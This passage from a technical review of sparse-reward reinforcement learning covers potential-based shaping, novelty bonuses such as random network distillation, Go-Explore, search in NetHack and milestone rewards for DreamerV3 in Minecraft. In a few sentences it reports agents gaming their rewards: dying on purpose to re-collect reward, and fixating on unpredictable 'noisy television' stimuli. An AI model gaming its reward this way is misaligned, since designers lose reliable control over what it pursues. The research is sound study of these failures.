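*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) had already given a precise version of this idea for Q-learning, which learns by predicting returns. The paper compares two learners. One starts with all its predictions at zero and receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping reward, but its predictions for each state s start at Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make exactly the same changes to their predictions.

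Q-learning moves its prediction for an action towards the reward plus γ times the best prediction in the next state. For the first learner, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. The second learner's error contains the same two terms, with γΦ(s′) coming from its prediction for the next state and −Φ(s) from its prediction for the current one. The errors are therefore equal at the first update, and both learners change their predictions by the same amount. This keeps the difference between their predictions constant, so the errors are equal at every later update too.

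That difference, Φ(s), is the same for all actions in a state, so a learner that chooses actions by comparing predictions within a state behaves identically in both cases. Most common rules for choosing actions, including greedy and ε-greedy, work this way. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where changing one prediction also changes others.

In the corridor, the potentials 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become the agent's initial guesses. The first time it tries both moves from square 2, it raises its prediction towards 0.2 for moving right but doesn't raise it for moving left. It now favors moving right without having received any reward. If a guess is too high, experience eventually corrects it, which is why the shaping can't change what the agent finally learns.

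A guess that is too low can do more damage. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. Finding the goal for the first time can take exponentially long if the initial predictions are below the true values, but the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions if they are above the true values and the environment is deterministic. R-max, the algorithm that assumes the best about untested actions, uses the same effect. So a designer can satisfy the theorem and still choose a potential that leaves the agent searching for an impractically long time.

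### How much faster a good potential makes learning

The theorem of 1999 has no bearing on speed, and theory on that question is much thinner. The most direct result comes from Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They assume that the designer can supply a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value V*(s), which is the return that the best policy earns from state s onwards. The estimate has to be correct within a factor β:

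Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The algorithm builds on a count-based exploration method, like those that use upper confidence bounds. It uses the estimate Ṽ in two places rather than adding F to the reward. It scales the bonus for untested actions by Ṽ, so unpromising states get a smaller bonus, and it caps the predicted value of each state s at βṼ(s).

The second change lets the agent ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the agent is at a fork where one branch is worth 1 and the other 0.4. With β = 1.5, the cap on the worse branch is at most 0.6. As soon as the agent learns where that branch leads, it can rule out the branch and every state reachable only through it. With β = 3, the cap could be as high as 1.2, and the agent might have to explore the whole branch.

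Gupta and colleagues prove that the main term of the regret, leaving out constants and logarithms, is then at most

nβṼ_max · √(S_remain · A · K)

where n, A and K are again the steps per episode, the actions and the episodes, and Ṽ_max is the largest value of the estimate. S_remain counts only the states that the estimate could not rule out. The comparable bound without shaping has n² in place of nβṼ_max and the full number of states S in place of S_remain. There is also a second term, which depends on how clearly the estimate separates good branches from bad ones but grows only logarithmically with K.

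Their experiments on small mazes agree with this. Shaping helped a lot in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and everything on one side was irrelevant. It helped much less in a single corridor, where the agent had nothing to rule out. Estimates with β = 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, and very large values of β hurt. Minecraft is more like the double corridor, since most of what a player can do has nothing to do with the dragon. But the researchers made their estimates by randomly distorting the true optimal values, which nobody has for Minecraft, and their algorithm needs a table of all states. The result explains why good shaping can save so much exploration, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of the savings in a game this large.

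Gupta and colleagues also say that practitioners rarely use the exact potential-based form and mostly write rewards by hand, accepting the risk of changing the best policy.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how much the choice of potential matters when the added reward has the exact potential-based form. On the lava task, they compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest path around the lava. They scored each run by its average success throughout training.

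| Potential on the lava task | Average success, 7 × 7 view | Average success, 5 × 5 view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest path | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The shortest-path potential clearly helped with the smaller view, but the statistical evidence for the larger view was borderline. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the share of early training episodes that ended in lava. The researchers had predicted this from the end correction. Their potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the correction also set the potential to 0 when the agent died, as if it had covered the remaining distance. Halfway along, stepping into the lava earned about +0.5, compared with at most +0.12 for a step towards the goal. Reaching the goal still gave a higher total reward over the episode, but an untrained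 agent had not learned that yet.

Even a good potential failed in some runs. On the easier task with a wall and a 5 × 5 view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. The researchers suspected the small bonus that a negative potential gives an agent for standing still. They added a constant to the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. The experiments covered two tiny tasks with one set of training settings, so the failure rates may not carry over to other problems. The failures do show that an agent may not find the best policy even when shaping leaves that policy unchanged.

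### Where a potential comes from

The ideal potential is V*. Klassen notes that with Φ = V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero, which makes learning easy because the agent no longer has to look ahead. But anyone who knew V* would have little left to learn. The shortest-path potential in the lava task required nearly as much knowledge, since the researchers computed it from a complete map that the agent couldn't see.

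Researchers have recently tried to derive potentials, or bounds that serve the same purpose, from recorded play. In *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Reboul and Halconruy (2025) extend the method of Gupta and colleagues by computing separate upper and lower limits on each state's value from a fixed set of recordings. Closer limits give a smaller bound on regret. Their method reduced regret in small artificial environments, but it assumes that the recordings reach every state with some minimum probability. Recordings of beginners who never leave the Overworld would not meet this assumption, because they would contain no states from the End.

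*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) addresses another weakness of recordings: the recorded player may have acted on information missing from the data. It derives upper limits on state values that account for the missing information, uses these limits as potentials, and proves a bound on the regret of an agent that learns with them.

An agent could also learn the potential while it plays, in which case Φ changes during training. To keep the guarantee, according to Bahrpeyma, the extra reward has to use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters, so that the terms still cancel. If a program stores past experience and later updates only one of the two potentials, the terms no longer cancel. Such extensions are easy to get wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how Behboudian and colleagues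 showed in 2022 that one method of converting other rewards into potential-based form can alter the best policy. They proposed gradually reducing the added rewards to zero by the end of training instead.

For the Ender Dragon task, the number of milestones reached is an easy potential to define, but it is coarse. It stays constant while the agent searches for a Nether fortress, however close the agent gets. A potential that increased as the agent approached would require the fortress's location, which differs in every new world.

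## Experiments that reward novelty or search from saved states

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching anything it hasn't seen before, in the hope that exploring will eventually lead it to the Nether fortress. Unlike a potential based on distance, it doesn't require anyone to know where the fortress is. At each step, the agent receives the external reward plus this intrinsic reward for novelty, and an ordinary method such as PPO maximises the sum.

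### From counts to random networks

The simplest novelty bonus is 1/√n for a state that the agent has visited n times. Neither this bonus nor the upper confidence bonuses that come with theoretical guarantees give any guidance in a large world, because nearly every state is new.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2016, called the pseudo-count. They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen image, based on the images so far. Suppose the model gives an image the probability ρ, and gives it ρ′ after training on it once more. If the image had really appeared N times among n images, these probabilities would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

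N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises its estimated probability from 1% to 1.98%, its pseudo-count is 1 and the image counts as new. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. An image that the agent has never seen before can therefore have a high pseudo-count if it looks like many others it has seen.

Another approach is to reward prediction errors. The agent trains a network to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and receives a bonus equal to the size of the error. The error tends to shrink as the agent gathers similar experience, so it works much like a count of visits. But Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that the error can also be large when the agent has found nothing new, because the outcome is random, the network lacks the information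 or capacity to predict it, or training went badly.

Their own method, random network distillation (RND), uses a prediction problem without randomness. It needs two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and turns an observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to output the same numbers for the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs:

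i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's numbers are meaningless, but they are always the same for the same observation, and a network of the right size can learn them. The remaining error mostly reflects how few similar observations the predictor has seen. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

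They also let the intrinsic return continue after the agent died, while the external return ended with the episode. This way, an agent that tries a difficult jump and falls doesn't lose all its future novelty rewards. Letting the external return continue as well would have encouraged reward hacking, since the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. After about two billion frames of training, RND agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Agents trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. The bonus didn't help in Pitfall, another Atari game with very rare rewards, where no agent scored above zero.

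These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By 2020 a search method had beaten the human world record in Montezuma's Revenge, and Matthews and colleagues regard the game as solved. They argue that it no longer suits research on exploration because its layout never changes.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues also tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, keeping everything else the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 400 points with this bonus, far fewer than with no bonus, and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The version of the game used in the test occasionally repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the network could not predict whether the next step near a doorway would carry the agent through. That uncertainty never went away, so the agent could keep collecting the bonus indefinitely.

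The noisy-television problem is named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents learned far more slowly, although with enough training some still reached the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes a similar problem with agents that kept firing a weapon. Its bonus avoids this by rewarding only observations that are several steps away from earlier ones, and firing produces an observation just one step away. Minecraft has many similar distractions, including rain, flames and wandering animals.

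Newer methods try to separate what an agent can still learn from what it can never learn. *Simulus* (2025) trains four prediction heads in one network and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. If an outcome is a coin toss, all four heads eventually predict even odds and the bonus disappears. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) aims to reward only the part of the prediction error that more training could remove.

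RND is not fully immune either, because even though its target is predictable, a television that keeps showing new pictures keeps supplying new inputs. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often settled into risky behavior, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suspected that such moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

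Better training would not necessarily solve the problem. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that even an agent that maximizes its intrinsic reward perfectly can pass up useful information. They describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and keeping a display on. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then turns the display off. The display shows random digits and colors according to a rule the agent already knows.

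Under a count-based bonus summed over at least 64 steps, every optimal policy keeps the display. Rewards for surprising observations and for influence over future observations lead to the same choice. But inspecting loses no information, because the agent could produce equivalent digits and colors by rolling dice. If it keeps the display, it can never be sure that a silent alarm won't ring later. Viteri and colleagues built this machine to make the rewards fail, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary games. They also prove that rewarding the total information gained avoids the problem if there are finitely many possibilities and no discounting.

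### Bonuses that run out

A novelty bonus has to fade as what it rewards becomes familiar. Burda and colleagues note that the policy therefore has to learn from each bonus before it fades and use it to reach the next.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this can fail. One is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising area. In Minecraft, an agent might enter the Nether a few times, use up the bonuses around the portal and die. If its policy then drifts towards unexplored caves in the Overworld, it gets no reward for returning to the Nether, even though it has not yet reached the fortress there. The other is derailment, in which the agent would benefit from going back but fails on the way, because exploration keeps adding random actions to a route that requires precision.

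The researchers tested a count-based bonus on a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. PPO without a bonus received no reward in a billion frames. The agent with the count-based bonus earned intrinsic rewards for touching the object, but it received no reward for success either. It never learned to grasp reliably, so it couldn't reach most of the situations that would have been new to it. They attribute this to derailment.

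Burda and colleagues found a different limit in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which opens one door. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the two doors at the end, which means giving up the immediate reward for opening two easier doors. RND agents rarely did this, because saving a key earned too little intrinsic reward to make up for the loss. The researchers concluded that their bonus helps with short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not with coordinating decisions over a long time. A player in the dragon task faces a similar choice between throwing an Ender pearl to teleport and saving it for an Eye of Ender.

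### Games with a new world every time

Novelty is harder to define when the layout changes every episode. A global bonus compares an observation with everything seen in training, while an episodic bonus compares it only with the current episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) credits episodic bonuses with much of the progress in games that generate new worlds.

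Novelty bonuses did not help in Craftax. Matthews and colleagues added three bonuses to PPO and trained each version ten times for a billion steps. RND and another bonus based on prediction error made no difference, and an episodic bonus called E3B significantly lowered the reward. However, agents trained with E3B ate a plant, one of the hardest achievements in the original Crafter, more often than any other agents.

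The researchers suspected that Craftax's milestone rewards were already dense enough and that the bonuses only distracted the agents. Measurements by Cornelisse support this for the beginning of the game. In 1,000 episodes, an untrained network reached 14 achievements at least once and entered the dungeon in 0.4% of episodes. But it never reached the other 53, and all the agents in the 2024 experiments stalled before the harder achievements, where an exploration bonus should have helped most. Dense rewards therefore seem to be only part of the explanation. The researchers also tested the bonuses on top of milestone rewards, so their results are weak evidence of how bonuses would work with a single reward at the end.

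*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from comparing 24 intrinsic rewards, partly in a fast version of Crafter. Agents first explored for 5 million steps using only the intrinsic reward. The researchers used this experience to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. A policy can practise inside this model. The agents then had 500,000 steps to learn the game's actual rewards. The best intrinsic reward, Never Give Up, multiplies novelty within the episode by novelty over all of training. It led to a score of 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that had only the 500,000 steps with the game's rewards.

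An agent without the exploration phase needed about 3.1 million steps to score 15.8. The bonus cut the number of steps with external reward by a factor of six, but raised the total to 5.5 million. It was also the best of 24 rewards paired with three kinds of world model, and many of the others gave no advantage over random exploration when the researchers tested the agents before the last phase. The method is useful if an agent must later learn many tasks in the same game, or if rewards are hard to obtain. For one task with a readily available reward, this experiment suggests that skipping the exploration phase takes fewer steps.

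People still explore Crafter much better than agents with intrinsic rewards do. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), adults who played for up to 20 minutes outscored these agents on all five measures of exploration. This may be more because of knowledge than better curiosity, since adults already know that trees provide wood and that pickaxes break stone. A reward for novelty alone doesn't distinguish a new kind of ore from a new arrangement of grass. Some researchers have therefore used a language model to judge what looks like progress in NetHack, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts.

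Even within one game, an agent trained on novelty tends to specialise. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) trained agents on novelty alone in Game Boy games, and each agent settled on a single high-reward trajectory. Training in rounds, with later agents rewarded only for what no earlier round had found, produced more variety. This method requires a record of past discoveries outside the policy.

### Go-Explore

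Go-Explore makes such a record the center of the method. Its designers introduced it in *Go-Explore* (2019), and Ecoffet and colleagues developed it further. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led to each. Because a game has far too many states to store separately, it groups similar ones into cells, for instance by shrinking the screen image until frames that look alike become identical. It then repeats four steps:

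1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions. In the Atari games, this lasts 100 steps, and the program repeats its previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

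The archive prevents detachment because the program can't forget a place it has stored. Returning first and exploring afterwards prevents derailment.

The search produces a list of actions, which may fail as soon as the game repeats one of them at random. A second phase therefore trains a policy, using the best routes as demonstrations. The agent practises from a point near the end of a route, and starts further back as it improves. Ecoffet and colleagues added random repeats during this phase, so the policy had to learn to recover from them. The average scores of the final policies were:

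| How the program returned | What defined a cell | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring a saved state | Shrunken screen image | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Restoring a saved state | Room, position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, keys and level | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Walking back | Room, position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, keys and level | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human, for comparison | | 4,753 | 6,463 |

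The human record for Montezuma's Revenge was 1.2 million points. On the robot task, the count-based agent had been unsuccessful. The search found ways to reach all four shelves in a fiftieth as many frames as that agent had used, and the trained policies succeeded 99% of the time.

Defining the cells better raised Go-Explore's score in Montezuma's Revenge about fortyfold, so the method still depends on a designer's judgment. The designer must decide which differences between states matter, instead of how much to reward them. For the Ender Dragon, one could define cells by the agent's inventory and the dimension it is in. This would probably work for the early steps, but it would put the whole search for a fortress in one cell and, like counting milestones, would not distinguish one stage of that search from another.

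### What saved states buy

Restoring a state takes no game steps and never fails. In the thirteen-step example, an agent that could repeat learned steps only half the time needed about 820,000 episodes, even with a reward for each step. A search that saves the game after every completed step needs about 1,300 attempts, because it never has to repeat a completed step. It doesn't need milestone rewards either, as long as its cells distinguish the steps. This is an ideal case, because a real archive also fills up with dead ends, such as a character with no food at the bottom of a cave, and the search wastes attempts on them.

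A program that can't restore saved states, such as one controlling a physical robot or playing a game on someone else's server, has to walk back to an earlier state. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy to do this by giving it the cells of an earlier route as a series of nearby goals. Each return uses game steps, but the policy also learns skills it can reuse. Exploring with this policy eventually found more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions. The scores for walking back were still rising when training ended, so the gap between the two methods in the table doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of restoring states.

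Saving states and returning to them also works outside games. *Returning to Development States* (2026) applies this method to coding agents. It restores the computer to a promising moment in a failed attempt and starts a fresh agent from there. The paper also mentions a variant of Go-Explore in which a language model picks the saved state.

Matthews and colleagues object that Go-Explore succeeded on Atari only because those games have a fixed layout and little randomness. This objection applies more to the policies Go-Explore produces than to its search. A policy trained to handle randomly repeated actions in one temple has had no practice in any other. The search can still work in a game that generates new worlds if it can save and restore the current one.

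### NetHack

NetHack is a harder test because every game has a new dungeon, chance constantly affects outcomes, and death is permanent. In a 2021 competition, participants could enter either trained agents or hand-written programs. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the hand-written bots' median score was more than four times that of the neural agents. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022, by the organisers) reports that no entrant came close to winning the game.

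The winning bot, AutoAscend, uses fixed rules to choose among eleven strategies for goals such as fighting monsters, finding safe food and exploring a level. Its programmers supplied knowledge that a learner would have to discover, so exploration could explain much of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks to imitate AutoAscend using more than three billion recorded steps, which removed most of the need to explore, and the networks still scored well below the bot.

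In November 2026, the software-testing company Antithesis reported a much stronger result using search. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) say their system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, the numbers that determine a game's dungeon and dice rolls. When it succeeds, the median time is under two minutes.

The system has two major advantages over an ordinary player. It can return to any earlier moment and try something else, because Antithesis runs the game on a simulated computer where the same inputs always produce the same result. If a monster kills the character, the search resumes from before the fight. The system can also retry chance events. If a blow misses, it can try other moves until the random result changes.

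The other advantage is guidance. Antithesis says that when its search beat Super Mario Bros., the only hints it had were the memory locations that hold Mario's position. For NetHack, Ryan and colleagues describe a system in which someone specifies part of how to do a task and the search finds the rest. They credit the fastest wins to capable AI agents using this tool. The NetHack result is strong evidence for combining search with prior knowledge, but it doesn't show how far novelty alone would get.

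The 80% is the share of dungeons in which the system found a winning path within five minutes, with unlimited retries in that time, so it also isn't a win rate in the usual sense. A player on a public server gets no retries within a game, and the language model that won in September, as Kenny reports, played under those conditions. The search produces a sequence of key presses for one seed, which would be useless in a different dungeon. A policy chooses each action based on its observations, so it might win in a dungeon it has never encountered.

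Turning such paths into a policy would take something like Go-Explore's second phase, with paths from many dungeons. Copying the paths directly could teach the policy to act as if it knew things it can't know. A path found by search may include an attack on a dangerous monster because the attack is certain to hit on that seed, but a player who can't predict the random rolls should run away. A search that restored saved Minecraft worlds until it killed the dragon would have the same problem. Its best route would go straight to a fortress found on an earlier try, while a policy in a new world would have to look for one.

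## Training from scratch with a reward for each milestone

The most common remedy for a sparse reward is to reward the agent for each milestone on the way to the goal. This requires neither saved states nor a measure of novelty. In Minecraft, the best evidence on how well this works comes from agents trained to mine a diamond.

### How much a diamond is worth

The MineRL platform rewards twelve items on the way to a diamond, and the reward roughly doubles from one item to the next. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) kept the twelve items but gave a flat reward of 1 for each. Its agent, usually called DreamerV3, is the third version of the Dreamer algorithm. The table compares the flat reward with exact doubling, a simplified version of MineRL's scheme.

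| Item | Flat reward | Total so far | Doubling reward | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 5 | 16 | 31 |
| Cobblestone | 1 | 6 | 32 | 63 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 7 | 64 | 127 |
| Iron ore | 1 | 8 | 128 | 255 |
| Furnace | 1 | 9 | 256 | 511 |
| Iron ingot | 1 | 10 | 512 | 1,023 |
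| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 11 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| Diamond | 1 | 12 | 2,048 | 4,095 |

Once an agent has the first eleven items, the diamond is the only reward left under either scheme, but the schemes can favor different policies when the agent has to risk one item for another. Suppose two policies always collect the first ten items. A careful policy gets the iron pickaxe in 90% of episodes but never has time to find a diamond. A hurried policy gets the pickaxe in 60% of episodes and a diamond in 20%. Without discounting, the careful policy earns slightly more on average under the flat rewards (10.9 against 10.8), while the hurried policy earns more under the doubling rewards (2,047 against about 1,945).

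Doubling the reward does little to make an agent pursue distant goals. At DreamerV3's discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward loses half its value in about twelve seconds, so doubling it only offsets a delay of that length. Doubling also makes learning harder in one respect, because the agent has to predict returns ranging from 1 to several thousand.

Hafner and colleagues chose flat rewards because they make the return easy to interpret. Apart from a small reward or penalty for gaining or losing health, the return is the number of items collected. They didn't compare flat rewards with rewards that increase with difficulty, so their results don't show which is better for learning. In Craftax, Matthews and colleagues made the opposite change, from flat rewards to larger ones for harder achievements.

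### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 trains three networks at the same time: a world model, a critic that predicts returns, and an actor (the policy) that chooses actions.

The world model compresses each observation into a short code and combines it with a memory of the episode so far. It uses both to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also has to reconstruct the original observation, so it learns from every frame, including the many without a reward.

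The actor and critic learn from imagined experience. Each imagined sequence starts from a recorded moment of play. The actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the result, repeating for about 16 steps, which is less than a second of Minecraft. The critic's prediction at the end stands in for all later rewards. The critic therefore learns to anticipate distant rewards gradually. It first learns to predict a high return just before the agent gets an iron pickaxe, then a little earlier, and so on. In the real game, the agent uses the actor's output without planning ahead.

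This design lets agents learn more from rare successes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports that its Minecraft agents trained on each recorded step about 32 times on average. The PPO agents in the same comparison used each batch of experience three times before discarding it.

DreamerV3 explores because its actor receives a small bonus for keeping its choices random. It has no novelty bonus. DreamerV3 scales large returns down to a range of roughly 0 to 1 but leaves small ones as they are, so the bonus for randomness matters most while the agent earns almost nothing. Hafner and colleagues explain that scaling up small returns would amplify noise and could stop exploration.

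### Changes to the game

An episode ended when the player died or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes at 20 steps a second). The agent received a 64 × 64 pixel image, its inventory, its health, hunger and breath, and the item it was holding. It also received the highest count of each item it had held so far in the episode, so it could tell which milestones it had already reached. Milestone rewards leave the goal unchanged if the agent can tell which milestones it has reached and loses the rewards for them when the episode ends. This setup met the first condition but not the second.

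Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to learn. Breaking a block normally means holding down a mouse button for up to several hundred steps. They estimated that a random policy with 25 possible actions has about a 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ chance of doing this for 400 steps in a row, so they made blocks break within a few steps, as earlier researchers had done. The agent could also craft an item with a single action, while a human player has to arrange the ingredients on a grid.

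Other changes fixed problems that the researchers found by playing the game themselves. The original environment ended the episode as soon as the player broke diamond ore, often before the diamond reached the inventory, so many successful agents would have missed the last reward. A short press of the jump key also sometimes had no effect.

These changes remove difficulties that have little to do with planning, but they make the task easier than ordinary Minecraft. "From scratch" here means only that the agent learned without human recordings, not that it used the same controls as a person.

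### What DreamerV3 achieved

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each. At twenty steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play, although the paper reports about 100 days. Training took about nine days on one graphics card, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel.

All ten agents found at least one diamond during training. None of the agents trained with the other three methods did, although some made an iron pickaxe. These were the average returns after 100 million steps:

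| Method | Average return | Runs that found a diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | All |
| IMPALA, a policy-gradient method | 7.1 | None |
| Rainbow, a form of Q-learning | 6.3 | None |
| PPO | 5.1 | None |

The researchers tuned some settings of IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, but kept the same settings for DreamerV3 and PPO as in their other experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't unfairly favor DreamerV3, though PPO might have done better with tuning.

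A return of 9.1 means that a typical episode ended around the furnace or iron ingot milestone. By the end of training, the agents found a diamond in 0.4% of episodes. If every episode lasted the full half hour, that is one diamond for every 125 hours of play, while an experienced person needs about 20 minutes. An agent trained on milestone rewards can therefore find a diamond, but this result doesn't show that it can learn to do so reliably.

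The discount factor may be part of the reason. It shrinks the reward for a diamond five minutes away to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the agent has almost no incentive to make a spare pickaxe.

The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on a set of 14 tasks. The techniques that stabilise the world model's training mattered most on average, followed by the scaling of returns. In another test, they stopped the world model from learning from one of two signals, rewards or the reconstruction of observations, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This fits the idea that a world model helps when rewards are rare, because it can learn how the game works before the agent has earned much reward. None of these tests changed the list of milestones.

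### An earlier curriculum

Before DreamerV3, an OpenAI agent had obtained a few diamond items without human recordings (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*). Hafner and colleagues claim only that DreamerV3 was the first to get diamonds with neither human data nor a curriculum, which is a schedule that sets what an agent practises next.

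In the earlier experiment, each task gave the agent five minutes to get a specific item from a list of 107, such as a sapling, a bucket or a diamond pickaxe. The agent earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded, then received another task in the same world. Each new episode had a 50% chance of starting with the inventory from the end of the last one, so the agent did not always start empty-handed. The game also had simplified crafting and an action that kept hitting a block for several steps.

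The researchers compared several ways of training and counted an item as learned if the agent got it in more than 5% of attempts.

| Reward and choice of items | Items learned, out of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| Reward for the requested item only, items chosen at random | 17 |
| Plus a bonus for every item on the list | 43 |
| Plus a bonus only for items not yet learned | About 70 |
| The same bonus, with more practice on items whose success rate is changing | 82 |

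The first agent learned to get only items available on the surface, such as dirt and wooden tools, and then stopped improving. Adding a bonus for every item led it underground, but an agent that had to find something difficult could now earn more by collecting easy items it already knew how to get. Removing an item from the bonus once the agent succeeded at it more than 10% of the time reduced this distraction and allowed the researchers to make the bonus ten times as large.

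Phasing out the reward for each milestone as the agent learns it is another way to limit the conflict between milestones and the goal. A policy that collects optional milestones then eventually loses its advantage over one that kills the dragon. But the agent still has to remember how to reach the milestones after it stops receiving the bonus.

The last row adds the curriculum. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that an agent can waste practice if its curriculum picks items with a middling success rate on the grounds that they seem neither too easy nor too hard. If only 20% of worlds start in a jungle, the success rate for jungle planks can't rise above 20%, even for an agent that has nothing left to learn about them.

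To measure learning progress, the program keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate for each item, one of which reacts more slowly. A gap between them means the success rate is changing. The program magnifies changes at low success rates, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%. It then assigns the items with the largest gaps most often.

The program also assigns an item more often when the agent's success rate on it falls. In a version that counted only improvements, the agent repeatedly forgot how to get underground items. When it got better at finding saplings, for example, the program assigned saplings more often. This kept the agent on the surface, where it got better at other surface items. Its underground skills faded until the program returned to them a thousand or more training updates later. This version still reached 79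 items at its best.

Each result comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics cards. The researchers say that runs varied little, and the difference between 17 and 82 is too large to be luck, though the difference between 79 and 82 could easily be.

### Does the list give away the route?

The twelve items in the DreamerV3 experiment look much like a walkthrough, because someone who already knew how to get a diamond chose them and each is a step towards the next. If the difficulty of the task is working out that a diamond requires a furnace, the designer has solved part of it in advance.

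The list of milestones specifies results but not how to achieve them. The agent gets a reward of 1 when iron ore enters its inventory, but it has to discover for itself that ore lies underground, what it looks like and that a stone pickaxe can mine it. The list also omits quantities. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but the agent gets a reward only for the first. PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow had the same twelve rewards and never found a diamond, so the list is not enough on its own.

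Hafner and colleagues don't report training DreamerV3 with a reward for the diamond alone, which would directly test whether an agent could succeed without the list of milestones. They describe the twelve rewards as sparse, which is reasonable for up to 36,000 steps, but it can give the impression that the agent learned from the diamond reward alone.

Two older experiments come close to the missing test. One used the agent that learned to get 17 items when it was rewarded only for the requested item. The match is inexact because this agent had easy requests as well as hard ones, and only about one request in a hundred was for a diamond. An agent that always had to get a diamond would practice the right task more but would have no easy successes to learn from.

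*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) used mazes built in Minecraft, the hardest of which had four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent that trained only on this maze made no progress, while agents that started with a single room and moved on to harder mazes learned it to an acceptable level. This method changed the world instead of the reward, but it addressed the same problem, which was that an agent with no early successes had nothing to learn from.

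These results suggest that the objection is partly right. A list of milestones removes most of the exploration between steps, because the agent no longer has to complete the whole chain by chance, but the agent still has to explore within each step. How much a list helps depends on how closely spaced its milestones are and how selective it is. The list of 107 items reveals less of the route to a diamond than the list of twelve because it also includes doors, signs and ladders, but an agent can spend its time on those instead.

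### Craftax and reachability

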